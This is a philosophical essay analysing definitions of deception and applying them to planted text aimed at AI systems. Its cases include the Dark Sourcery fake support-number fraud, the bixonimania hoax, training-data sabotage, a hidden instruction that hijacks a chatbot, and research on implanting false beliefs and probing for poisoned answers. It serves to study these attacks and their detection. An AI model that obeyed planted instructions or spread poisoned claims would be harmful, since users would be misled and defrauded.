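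The third condition doesn't require X to be false, so, oddly, a true statement can count as deception. Ibbieta's guards believed what he told them and searched the cemetery, which was reasonable given that belief. He didn't believe it himself, and he benefited from the search because they released him. He therefore meets all three conditions, even though his statement turned out to be true. The third condition also refers to what the signaller believes, although Chen and colleagues present their definition as not presupposing mental states. Elsewhere in the survey they describe deception as causing false beliefs, so it matters which formulation one applies.

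They also propose three signs that a falsehood is part of a strategy, which an observer can check without knowing what the sender thinks. The false signal becomes more likely the more the sender stands to gain, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. A market trader might blame a faulty scale for one overcharge, but the excuse is hard to believe if the scale reads too high mainly for expensive goods, week after week, and customers pay what it shows.

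It is hard to say what counts as a benefit, however. Someone who comforts a dying friend with a falsehood deceives the friend on the traditional definition, but may gain nothing from it. The speaker's relief could count as a benefit, since Chen and colleagues allow indirect ones. But if every satisfaction counts, almost any intentional falsehood benefits the person who tells it, so requiring a benefit excludes very little.

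In another survey called *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. This definition doesn't require a benefit. A shop assistant on commission who tells every customer that the coat suits them fits it well, and we can judge this without knowing what the assistant thinks of the coats. Park and colleagues defend the definition on practical grounds, because they are concerned with risk and a regular pattern of false beliefs does harm whatever its cause.

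The word "systematic" excludes accidents, but it also makes a single, carefully planned lie hard to classify. The other half of the definition is very broad, since Park and colleagues count imitating text as an outcome other than truth. By the same reasoning, a trainee who picks up the older staff's sayings and repeats them to every patient, including the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, would be deceiving the patients. Most people would say the trainee was mistaken.

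### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

Another approach keeps intention and belief in its definition of deception but defines both by what someone does. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from Carson's definition. A structural causal game is a diagram that shows which decisions each player makes, what each player can see and how the outcome affects each of them.

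In their main example, army S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows which it is, but its opponent T doesn't. S can defend or retreat, and T can attack or hold back. S gets 2 points if T holds back, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T gets 1 point for attacking when S is weak or holding back when S is strong.

Suppose T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S then gets 2 + 0 = 2 points for defending and 0 + 1 = 1 point for retreating, so it does better by bluffing. T has no reason to attack an army that defends, because attacking would be the right move only one time in ten. The result is stable, with S always defending and T never attacking.

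The definition of deception rests on two others. Let φ be a claim, here "S is strong", and let D be a player's decision. A player believes φ if they act as they would if they knew that φ was true, and would act differently if they knew that it was false:

D = D(knowing φ) ≠ D(knowing ¬φ)

A player intends to influence something if that was the reason for their decision, so that they would have decided differently had the effect already been in place. S then deceives T about φ if

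Iₛ(Dₜ) ∧ Bₜ(φ) ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬Bₛ(φ)

where I stands for "intends to bring about", B for "believes" and ∧ for "and". In words, S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes φ, φ is false, and S does not believe φ. The intention concerns what T does, whereas in the traditional definition it concerns what the victim believes.

A weak S that defends meets all four conditions. If T would not have attacked either way, S would have retreated, so it defended to keep T from attacking. T acts as if S were strong and would attack if it knew S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the test for belief, it doesn't believe that it is strong.

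Ward and colleagues also give two cases that don't count as deception under their definition. In the first, one submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the second crew gets the position wrong, which the first crew didn't intend. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 percent accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire meant the player to accept the call, but believed it was correct.

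The behavioural test for belief can go wrong, though. A commander might miscount and sincerely think that a weak army is strong. If they would have defended either way, then by this test they don't believe the army is strong, and their honest mistake seems to count as deception under the definition. The researchers themselves warn that behaviour may not reveal what someone believes or intends.

An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), defines an incentive to deceive without referring to belief or intention. S has this incentive if S has reason to influence T only while T can't see the truth, and T would act differently after seeing it. This covers silence, and even keeping T from facts that S doesn't know either. A manager who stops an auditor from opening a file that neither of them has read could qualify. But someone can have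 an incentive to deceive and still be honest.

### The problem of honest mistakes

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a draft marked as work in progress, Thormann (2026) argues that definitions based on behaviour alone can't reliably separate deception from error. In his example, it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday. She tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar, and he laughs at her for not knowing what day it is. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, which convinces him that it is Tuesday. She has passed on her own mistake, and hardly anyone would call that deception.

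But Mary's statement seems deceptive under two recent definitions. Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Mary's statement does that. Leonard Dung describes a minimal capacity to deceive as the capacity to cause false beliefs because those beliefs serve one's goals. John's false belief served Mary's goal of not being laughed at.

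The objection works better against Tarsney's definition than against Dung's. Mary would have shown John the phone if it had been Tuesday, so one can argue that she gained nothing from his belief being false. Neither philosopher was offering a complete definition of deception, as Thormann acknowledges, and Dung agrees that beliefs matter more than goals where a system has them. The formal definition from Chen and colleagues classifies Mary's case correctly, but only because it compares John's new belief with hers. This supports Thormann's main point that identifying deception requires knowing something about what the speaker believes.

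He therefore replaces belief and desire with simpler versions, which he calls g-beliefs and g-desires. These are internal states that together steer behaviour so that, if the system's g-beliefs are true, it tends to bring about what it g-desires. They must also combine flexibly, so that different pairs lead to different behaviour. Even a thermostat has them, though only about temperature. Someone strategically deceives another person if they cause that person to believe something false, g-believe that it is false, and act because they g-desire that the person believe it and g-believe that the act will have that effect. Mary g-believes that it is Tuesday, so she isn't a deceiver. But an investigator who applies this definition must find out about internal states, and the behavioural definitions were designed to avoid that.

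### Disinformation

These definitions all describe what one person does to another, whereas disinformation is a property of the material itself. Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, defines it as misleading information that has the function of misleading. His typical examples are deceptive advertising, forged documents, fake maps and manipulated Wikipedia entries. He argues that earlier accounts wrongly left out several kinds, including visual disinformation and true disinformation, which is accurate but still misleads.

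If a librarian gives a reader a map that she trusts, but that someone long dead forged, she doesn't deceive the reader on the traditional definition. The map is still disinformation, because its function is to mislead. Calling something disinformation therefore doesn't settle whether the last person to pass it on deceived anyone.

*Knowledge and Disinformation* also drops the requirement that disinformation have the function of misleading. It counts as disinformation any content that is disposed to produce ignorance in its context under normal conditions. This definition resembles Chisholm and Feehan's broad view of deception, on which leaving someone without a true belief counts as deceiving them. It also means that checking whether statements are true won't catch all disinformation.

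The table compares the conditions in the main definitions.

| Definition | Must a false belief result? | Is intention required? | What must the deceiver think of the claim? | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Yes | Yes | That it is false | None |
| Carson | Yes | Yes | Anything except that it is true | None |
| Mahon, with the evidence condition | Yes, new or continued | Yes | That it is false | The belief rests on evidence that the deceiver brought about |
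| Chisholm and Feehan | No, lacking a true belief is enough | No | Anything | The deceiver causes or allows the result |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | No | Anything | A systematic pattern that serves an end other than truth |
| Ward and colleagues (2023) | Yes, judged by behaviour | Yes, to bring about the victim's decision | Anything except that it is true, judged by behaviour | None |
| Chen and colleagues, formal version | No, but it must differ from the signaller's belief | No | Something other than what the receiver comes to believe | The receiver acts rationally on the belief, and the signaller gains or could gain |
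| Thormann, strategic deception | Yes, or the victim fails to gain a true one | A g-desire for the false belief is enough | That it is false (a g-belief) | The deceiver g-believes that the act will work |
| Fallis, disinformation | No, the definition concerns the information | No, a misleading function is enough | Anything | The information is misleading |

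## Does the person who plants the text deceive the user?

It is often hard to tell what the person who planted a text wanted. The intent is clearer in Dark Sourcery, a fraud that came to light in September 2026, because the fraudsters make money only if people believe them. Three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, found the fraudsters filling the web with false customer-service numbers for well-known companies, where ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews could pick them up. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, someone who asks how to cancel a flight may get a number that looks genuine but leads to the fraudsters' call centre. The staff sound professional and offer to help, then charge far more than the airline would.

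### What the researchers saw and what they inferred

The fraudsters plant posts, PDF files, reviews and imitation support pages, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) ("Israeli experts"). Globes reports that thousands of new posts appear every day, some of them on government and university websites. The fraudsters put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers to get them past filters, and AI systems still treat the numbers as reliable. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* ("Dark Sourcery hits 374 companies by manipulating chatbots' answers") cites Simon, vice-president of research at the firm Vigilance Security, who explained that the fraudsters combine respected sites with forums, social networks and reviews. One planted text offered support for HP printers.

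The researchers also phoned some of the numbers. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* ("Ask ChatGPT for help and it may send you to fraudsters"), the people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to card details. This is good evidence that at least those numbers belonged to impostors. If a directory had carelessly copied an outdated number, nobody would have answered it pretending to be the company.

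The scale is less certain. The researchers detected attacks on 374 brands with their own system, and IlSoftware.it cautions that this is not an independent census. An attack on a brand may also not produce a false answer about it, and NEWSru.co.il says only that chatbots can give out the false contacts in some cases. OpenAI closed the researchers' report because it could not reproduce the results reliably. Chatbots' answers vary, so the false answers may still have appeared, but it is unclear how often they do. According to Kurir, nobody knows how many people have fallen for the fraud.

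The researchers also had to infer that the fraudsters were targeting AI systems. Fraudsters were pushing false support pages up ordinary search results long before chatbots could search the web, and they may not care which product shows the number. This uncertainty matters little here, because someone who plants a false number for any search tool to find has the same intention towards whoever reads it as someone who targets chatbots.

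### How the definitions apply

Suppose a passenger asks a chatbot for Lufthansa's support number, gets the fraudsters' number and believes it is correct. The person who answers her call tells an ordinary lie by claiming to work for Lufthansa. The question here is whether the people who planted the number deceived her before she called.

On the traditional definition, the fraudsters deceived the passenger. The planted page gave her a false belief. They knew the number was their own and intended her to believe otherwise. We can infer this intention because their plan required the false belief. If nobody believed the number, they would get no calls and no money. Carson's wider definition also fits.

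Mahon's evidence condition is harder to settle. The fraudsters wrote their pages themselves, like Andrew when he is the author of the vampire book. But Ben read the book, while the passenger saw only a chatbot's answer. That answer is her evidence, so the condition holds only if the fraudsters brought it about by planting the page, and showing this requires a separate argument about the chatbot's role.

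The behavioural definitions give the same result. By Ward and colleagues' test, the passenger believes the number is Lufthansa's, because she would not call it if she knew whose it was. The fraudsters want her to call, and they would not plant a number that belonged to the airline. Her call also benefits them and is sensible given what she believes, as Chen and colleagues' formal definition requires. A campaign against hundreds of brands for money easily counts as systematic in Park and colleagues' sense. The choice of targets fits too, since customers of airlines, banks and travel sites expect to give card details over the phone.

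Thormann's definition fits the whole campaign better than it fits any single post. It requires the deceiver to expect the act to produce the false belief. A fraudster who posts thousands of reviews probably expects most of them to achieve nothing, but he does expect the reviews together to fool someone. People who send a million scam emails are in the same position, and we would still say they deceive the people who fall for them, even though each email was likely to fail.

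### No conversation and no particular victim

The fraudsters can deceive the passenger without saying anything to her, because deceiving someone doesn't require addressing them. They publish some text, and a chatbot tells her something much later. The two men who mislead the FBI over a tapped phone line don't address the FBI either. Lying does require an addressee, but it can have a very wide audience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone can lie by publishing an untruthful report or by making a false statement in a magazine advertisement, in which case the readers are the addressees. The fraudsters therefore lie to anyone who reads their pages. It is less clear whether they lie to the passenger, who never sees those pages, but they can deceive her without lying to her.

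People also say things mainly so that others will repeat them. Mary Kate McGowan explores how this kind of indirection can be duplicitous and misleading in *On Media Reports, Politicians, Indirection, and Duplicity* (2023), using the example of politicians who produce sound bites for the media. A news report names the politician, so the audience can consider the motive. But the passenger may get a number with no sign of who supplied it, so the fraud can work better than if the fraudsters spoke to her themselves.

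The fraudsters have also never heard of the passenger, but they intend to deceive whoever asks for the airline's number, and that includes her. Requiring them to have a particular person in mind would excuse almost every false advertisement, and also the forger who spends a fake banknote without caring who ends up with it. Not everyone who asks for the number is a victim, however. The researchers who phoned the call centres received the same number, but they already knew it was false.

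### Deceiving through an innocent intermediary

The chatbot may seem to make a bigger difference, since it chose the page and wrote the answer. For comparison, suppose a fraudster leaves a card with a false airline number at a hotel's front desk. The receptionist thinks the card is genuine and reads the number to a guest. She is an innocent intermediary, meaning someone or something that passes on a falsehood without knowing it is false. She has misled the guest, but on the traditional definition she hasn't deceived him, because she believed what she told him.

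If her involvement also meant that the fraudster hadn't deceived the guest, nobody would have deceived him, even though someone planned the exact mistake he made. Anyone could then avoid deceiving people by finding an honest person to deliver the message. That is hard to accept. The guest believes the number because the fraudster wanted guests to believe it and arranged for them to hear it from someone they trust.

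But a go-between can change who is responsible. Suppose the receptionist learns that the number is false and reads it out anyway because she dislikes the guest. She now deceives him herself, and one could argue that her decision explains his false belief better than the card does. Her decision matters in this way because she knows the number is false. The innocent receptionist doesn't know, so she has made no decision to mislead anyone that could replace the fraudster's as the explanation. The legal doctrine of innocent agency follows similar reasoning.

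The argument holds whether or not a chatbot can have beliefs, though a critic may object that a chatbot has none and so, unlike a receptionist, can't be innocent or guilty. If it can have beliefs and takes the number to be genuine, it is in the innocent receptionist's position. If it can't, it is more like the cash machine through which a person can lie to a bank, or a sign that someone has tampered with. In either case, no one between the person who planted the number and the passenger has knowingly chosen to mislead the passenger. A system that could recognise the number as fraudulent and gave it out anyway would be a harder case, like that of the spiteful receptionist.

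Rewording is a more serious problem when it changes what people come to believe. A phone number usually survives a paraphrase, but the answer need not quote any one page, as IlSoftware.it points out, and a model can combine material from several. Suppose it swaps two digits and the passenger reaches a bakery. The fraudsters wanted her to have a false belief about Lufthansa's number, and she has one, but not the one they planned. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which an intended kind of result comes about by an unintended route. It seems fairer to call it a failed attempt to deceive her that happened to cause a mistake. Likewise, if the model adds on its own that the line is open all night, the fraudsters haven't deceived her about the opening hours. They deceive her only where the answer keeps what they wanted her to believe.

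The provider's name gives the answer an authority that the fraudsters did nothing to earn. This doesn't excuse them, since the man with the card uses the hotel's reputation in the same way. Lasker told Globes that people are wary of links in emails but completely trust a number that an AI system states as fact and several sources confirm. In this fraud the confirmation may be false as well, because the fraudsters can post the same number in many places. A passenger who sees three links under the answer may think that three independent sources agree. If so, the fraudsters have deceived her about both the number and the support for it.

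### If the user doesn't believe the answer

If a passenger distrusts the answer and checks the airline's website, the fraudsters have only tried to deceive her. Planting the text is therefore never enough by itself to deceive someone. How much deception a campaign causes depends on how many people believe the answers, and there is little evidence about how many do.

Globes cites unnamed studies that found 92 percent of users accept AI answers as established fact without verifying them. Even if the figure is accurate, failing to check an answer is different from believing it. People often don't check an answer because they don't care much whether it is right. They may also be more careful with a bank's phone number than with a film's release date, or less careful if their flight has just been cancelled.

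How people act on an answer is better evidence of whether they believe it. Someone who reads out their card number to a stranger almost certainly believes that the stranger works for the bank. IlSoftware.it mentions reports, relayed by the Japanese site GIGAZINE, that people had payment details stolen after calling false phone numbers that AI systems gave them. If the reports are accurate, some attempts to deceive users succeeded.

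Two similar frauds also depend on people acting on what they read. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found links to cloned shops in ChatGPT's shopping results. Some imitated the British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley, which no longer had an official website after another company absorbed it in 2026. The clones take orders, deliver nothing and steal the buyers' payment details. OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index. In the other fraud, Microsoft saw criminals get AI tools to recommend fake download pages for common computer utilities, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites*. Anyone who installs a program from these pages gives the criminals access to their computer.

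A shopper who pays a cloned shop has a false belief by almost any standard. But Ask Silver's finding is about the links ChatGPT displayed, and most people who saw them may never have clicked. An experiment could measure belief more directly by showing one group a planted claim in a chatbot's answer and another group the same claim on its original page, then asking both whether they believe it. It could also record who dials a planted phone number, since people sometimes act on an answer they would call only probably right.

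### Sincere believers and republishers

Suppose a man wrongly believes that a herbal tea cures migraine. He plants this claim on dozens of websites, and chatbots repeat it. On the traditional definition and on Carson's, he doesn't deceive anyone about the tea, because he believes what he wrote. Chen and colleagues' formal definition also excludes him, because readers end up believing what he believes. Park and colleagues' definition could include him if he systematically produces false beliefs for some purpose other than truth, such as selling the tea.

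But perhaps he posted as forty invented patients, each claiming to have recovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a speaker can deceive someone about something other than the content of a statement, for instance by telling the truth in a fake accent. Similarly, the man can be sincere about the tea while deceiving people about who is speaking and how many agree.

Whether this second deception reaches the user depends on what the chatbot says. If it says that many patients report relief, the user may well come to believe in patients who don't exist. If it says only that the tea cures migraine, the invented names may have made the page easier to find, but the user perhaps has no false belief about the witnesses, only the one about the tea, which the man shares.

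Republishers raise the opposite problem, since they may know that a claim is false without having written it. The Pravda network, for example, mostly republishes other people's material. On the traditional definition, a republisher who knows that a claim is false and intends users to believe it deceives those who do, no matter who wrote it. On Mahon's definition, the republisher seems not to deceive them, because somebody else wrote the claim, as in the case where Andrew gets someone to read another person's book about vampires.

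However, republishing for AI systems is easier to classify than lending a book. Each copy is another page a search can find, and fifty copies can make one person's claim look like common knowledge. The republisher didn't invent the claim but did create the appearance of agreement, which is itself evidence. If that appearance helps convince the user, even Mahon's condition seems to be met.

The republisher's state of mind still matters. Globes reports that after websites delete the fraudsters' posts in the Dark Sourcery campaign, copies on sites such as archive.org still supply AI systems with the false phone numbers. The operators of an archive that saves web pages automatically aren't trying to make anyone believe a particular number, so on the traditional definition they don't deceive the people who call. They could count as deceivers on Chisholm and Feehan's broader account, because they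 allow the false belief to arise. That seems a good reason to prefer a narrower account for assigning blame, although a security team would want to remove the archived copy either way.

### Sabotage with no particular belief in view

Some people might want to damage AI models without persuading anyone of anything. For example, activists who object to companies training on other people's writing without permission might serve corrupted text to the programs that collect training data. They would hope to make the resulting models useless, without caring what the models get wrong.

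If the models only write gibberish, as in the experiment with 250 planted documents, the activists deceive no users. If the models produce plausible errors, some users will believe them. Whether the activists intended this depends on how they meant the sabotage to work. They may hope that the errors will be so obvious that people stop using the product. If a user believes an error anyway, that is an unwanted side effect. On the traditional definition, the activists have then misled the user, perhaps recklessly, but haven't deceived them.

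Other activists might want subtle errors that do harm before anyone discovers them, so that the company loses its customers' trust. This plan works only if somebody believes something false. The activists have no particular false belief in mind, but they can intend to deceive without choosing the falsehood, just as the fraudsters intend to deceive without choosing the victim. If the activists wrote false statements into the data and a user comes to believe one, they seem to meet the traditional definition. If they used a program to scramble facts at random, they may not know which statements are false, so Carson's definition fits better.

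The functional definitions classify the case differently. Park and colleagues' definition can cover even the activists who want users to notice the errors, provided that false beliefs are a regular result and help the sabotage. It does not cover them if false beliefs only hinder the sabotage, because the beliefs are then not a means to anything. Under Chen and colleagues' formal version, the answer depends on whether the activists gain from what a misled user does. They might gain if a user's serious mistake discredits the company, but otherwise they gain nothing.

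The activists may also deceive the company. If an engineer inspects the planted pages and approves them as ordinary writing, the engineer forms the false belief the activists wanted. If software collects the pages and nobody looks at them, it is hard to identify anyone whose beliefs about them changed. The errors could still harm users in either case, so the amount of harm doesn't determine who deceived whom.

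### The invented eye disease

Researchers also plant falsehoods to find out whether AI systems will repeat them. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden invented bixonimania, a disease that supposedly affected the eyes after computer use. Two blog posts about it appeared on Medium on 15 March 2024. Two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) followed on the academic network SciProfiles on 26 April and 6 May, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026).

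The hoaxers left plenty of clues to give AI systems every chance to notice that the disease was fake. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, did not exist, and one paper thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy". The funders included the Galactic Triad and the University of Fellowship of the Ring, according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot still presented the disease as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor.

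Like the fraudsters, the researchers knew their claim was false, but they didn't need any patient to believe it. They could ask the chatbots about the disease themselves and record the answers, so the experiment would have worked equally well if every other user had disbelieved the claim. On the traditional definition, they probably did not deceive the chatbots' users about bixonimania. If a person at SciProfiles checked the preprints and accepted them as real research, that person was more plausibly deceived, because the plan depended on the papers going online.

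The clues are a weaker defence than they seem. They could warn someone who read the papers, but there is no reason for a chatbot's summary of the disease to include the acknowledgements, so a worried patient would see the false claim without the clues. Germain's hot-dog ranking carried a similar risk, though a mistaken belief about hot dogs is unlikely to affect anyone's health. Researchers who can foresee such false beliefs may be responsible for them, even if they didn't intend them. The OECD entry's summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, describes users as misled but doesn't identify any.

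*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted the paper, but only after an inquiry from *Nature*, according to AI Central, a Substack newsletter, which also says that nobody involved in publishing the paper had caught the problem. Whether the researchers found the preprints through a chatbot or an ordinary search, they seem to have been misled by people who weren't targeting them.

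The hoax then led to a false claim that its inventors had not written. AI Central reports that in May a viral thread claimed ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The number was actually OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day. If the thread's author misread the figure, the claim was an honest mistake, and the Gothenburg researchers did not deceive the people who believed it.

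## Does the AI system itself deceive, or is it deceived?

When a chatbot gives a passenger the fraudsters' phone number, she believes a sentence the chatbot wrote. The fraudsters deceive her, but the chatbot's role is still unclear. It might be deceiving her too, the fraudsters might have deceived it first, or it might only be passing along their false information. Or perhaps its answer is deceptive even though the chatbot deceives nobody.

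### Who holds which view

Most of the people who come closest to these four views weren't writing about planted text. Park and colleagues' definition most strongly supports calling the chatbot a deceiver, because it doesn't depend on what the system thinks.

Security researchers tend to describe the system as a victim. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on detecting poisoned answers, describes attacks that "mislead the LLM into generating target poisoned responses". This wording may be only figurative, as when an engineer talks of fooling a smoke alarm. Thormann takes the idea more literally. He deliberately defines deception so that an AI system can be deceived, as long as it has g-beliefs, his simplified version of beliefs.

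Anyone who doubts that language models have beliefs will probably prefer the channel view. Thormann cites Emily Bender and colleagues, who described language models as stochastic parrots that repeat patterns of wording from their training data. If that is right, the chatbot doesn't deceive the passenger, just as a photocopier doesn't deceive someone who reads a copied forgery. Thormann also cites philosophers, such as Cappelen and Dever, who think models do have beliefs because that assumption best explains the models' behaviour.

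Christian Tarsney comes closest to the fourth view. His definition of deceptive statements doesn't refer to the speaker's beliefs or goals.

### What the definitions say about the chatbot

On the traditional definition, the chatbot deceives the passenger only if it believes the number is false and gives it to her so that she will think it is correct. A chatbot without beliefs can't do this, and one that has beliefs and believed the fraudsters' page gave her the wrong number by mistake. Thormann's definition gives the same result.

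Carson's definition is harder to apply for people who deny that chatbots have beliefs. It requires that the deceiver not believe the claim, and something with no beliefs automatically meets that condition. The chatbot would then resemble Michael, who vouched for a bridge he knew nothing about, except that Michael intended to convince Gertrude. Whether chatbots have intentions is as disputed as whether they have beliefs, so Carson's definition moves the dispute from belief to intention.

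Ward and colleagues define intention and belief by behaviour, so we can apply their test without settling what goes on inside the system. The chatbot intends to influence the passenger's decision only if it would have answered differently had she already decided to call, and there is no reason to think it would. It also seems to believe, in their sense, that the number is Lufthansa's, because it acts as if it knew this and would presumably leave the number out if it knew whose it really was. So on these definitions, it doesn't deceive her.

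The same test can show whether the fraudsters deceive the chatbot. Let φ be "this is Lufthansa's number", F the fraudsters, C the chatbot and D the chatbot's decision to give the number. The conditions become

I_F(D) ∧ B_C(φ) ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬B_F(φ)

The chatbot is the fraudsters' victim because all four conditions hold: they intend it to give the number, it acts as if φ were true, φ is false, and they don't believe φ. Ward and colleagues note that philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means acting as though one were certain of it. Their test measures acceptance, so a chatbot can be a victim in this sense without having a mind.

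The result may change if the planted text is an instruction. Suppose a hidden line tells the chatbot to give this number whatever else it finds, and the chatbot obeys even though the airline's own contact page is among its search results. If knowing that φ is false would not change its answer, the chatbot doesn't believe φ by this test. In that case, the fraudsters have taken control of the chatbot without deceiving it. The comparison with an innocent receptionist is also weaker, because she would be reading out the number on the card with the correct number in front of her.

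### Whose purpose counts?

Definitions based on benefit, such as Kenton and colleagues', have a different problem, which is that the result depends on who counts as the sender. The passenger's call benefits the fraudsters, while the chatbot gains nothing. The answer she gets is therefore deception if the fraudsters are the sender, but an error if the chatbot is. Chen and colleagues' formal definition has the same problem.

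Suppose the provider then starts earning a commission on every call prompted by one of the chatbot's answers. Nobody has learned anything new about the number, and the chatbot gives the same answers as before. But if the provider's income counts as a benefit to the system, one of the conditions for deception is now met. It seems odd that a change in the provider's business could make the chatbot less honest.

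A defender could say that a benefit counts only if it helps explain why the system sends the signal. The new commission doesn't explain the chatbot's answer, so on this view the chatbot still makes an error. If the provider later trained the chatbot to maximise commissions, the benefit would help explain its answers, and it would be more reasonable to call them deceptive.

Park and colleagues require the false belief to be a means to some end. The passenger's belief is clearly a means to the fraudsters' income. Park and colleagues also count imitating text as an end other than truth, so on their reading a chatbot that regularly repeats planted text could be a deceiver too. But the model imitates text equally well whether or not she believes the answer, so on a stricter reading her belief is only a side effect of what the chatbot does.

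Thormann discusses a similar case without a manipulator, in which people on internet forums claim that Unicode, the standard set of characters for computers, has a seahorse emoji. It doesn't, but a model trained on their posts represents the claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks, it answers that the emoji exists and convinces her by linking to a forum post. This statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition. The model might even be capable of deception by Leonard Dung's definition, if it has the goal of pleasing users and convincing them serves that goal. Thormann doesn't think the model strategically deceives the user, because its answer agrees with its own g-beliefs.

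A model learns the same thing from false posts whether the people who wrote them were sincerely mistaken or playing a prank. Only the pranksters could have deceived the model, but this doesn't affect whether the model deceives the user.

### Reading a page and learning from it

Mahon's evidence condition, which separates Andrew's brain surgery from the book he wrote himself, may give different results for retrieval and training. The model uses a retrieved page when it answers and can compare it with other pages, so planting a false page is much like giving Ben false testimony to read. If the model accepts the claim, it does so because of the page's content, which the manipulator wrote for that purpose.

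Training software adjusts a model's numbers to fit any text it is given, whether an encyclopedia entry or random characters, without the model first deciding whether to accept it. Someone who plants a document in the training data therefore changes the system that will later evaluate other claims. This is closer to operating on Ben's brain, so on Mahon's definition the manipulator may have altered the model without deceiving it. The manipulator can still deceive the people who read the model's answers.

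One reply is that people also change physically when they learn. Ben's brain is different after he reads the book, and years later he may believe in vampires without remembering why. Unlike the surgery, a training document contains claims and reasons that the model can learn from. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies suggesting that when training documents conflict, models favour claims that appear more often or come from sources that look trustworthy. A human reader might favour claims for the same reasons.

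### How deeply can a model hold a planted claim?

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of making a model accept a false claim. Their 24 claims ranged from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They planted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta.

The first method put the claim in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. It used the best of 20 prompts that another model wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second method, knowledge editing, changed selected numbers inside the model to replace one fact with another. The third trained the model further on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web documents and 40,000 invented ones, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true.

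They then tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, so the researchers asked for things like code for a smart oven and an estimate of a bakery's equipment budget. They also put the model under pressure by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, asking it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns.

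Both the prompts and the documents got the model to use most claims in related tasks, while editing mostly failed. Under pressure, models often abandoned claims they had only seen in the prompt, but models trained on the documents usually kept them, except for some of the most absurd ones. Longer reasoning didn't change this much. In a separate test on six planted claims, a Qwen model mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

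Editing, the method most like brain surgery, worked worst. The documents worked better when they were varied and the claim was plausible, as one would expect of a persuasive book. These results give some support to the view that models learn from text as evidence, but they aren't conclusive. The editing tool was built for simple facts and had to plant long stories one sentence at a time. Plausible claims may also be easier to plant just because they conflict with less of the model's earlier training, without the model weighing any evidence.

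The results make it harder to say that the system is deceived. Text supplied with the question most clearly counts as evidence, but the model often dropped the resulting claims when challenged. Training produced something more like a lasting belief, but it is less clear that the model bases this belief on evidence. So neither supplied text nor training clearly meets both of Mahon's requirements.

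Slocum and colleagues tested system prompts, though, and a model may treat a web page differently. Most of the claims they tested also contradicted what the model had learned, whereas it may have learned nothing about an airline's phone number. Without conflicting information, a model may keep the planted number for longer.

### Looking for disbelief inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a statement is true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied them to the planted claims. For most of the claims that weren't absurd, the probes classified the planted version as true and the correct version as false. This happened even when the claim was only in the prompt, although models often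 gave up such claims under pressure. A probe's result alone therefore can't show that a model holds a claim firmly.

In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes caught most of the false claims planted through documents, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers warn that even when a probe catches a claim, the model may not disbelieve it. For example, their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe might be detecting traces of those words.

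Tan and colleagues used a model's activations to detect retrieval poisoning. They recorded the activations at the last token of the input, just before the model starts its answer, and trained a classifier to separate poisoned answers from correct ones. Across five models and three collections of questions, the classifier caught 97.0 to 99.9 percent of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7.0 percent of the correct ones. In one set of tests, it did about as well when the store held only one planted passage per question. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and are now old.

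These results don't show that the models knew the planted claims were false. The model gave wrong answers after reading planted text and right answers after reading accurate text, so the classifier could be picking up the unusual wording of the planted passages or a conflict with what the model had learned. To find out, researchers could test the classifier on accurate pages that contradict the model's outdated knowledge. If it flagged those too, it would be detecting surprise or conflict rather than falsehood.

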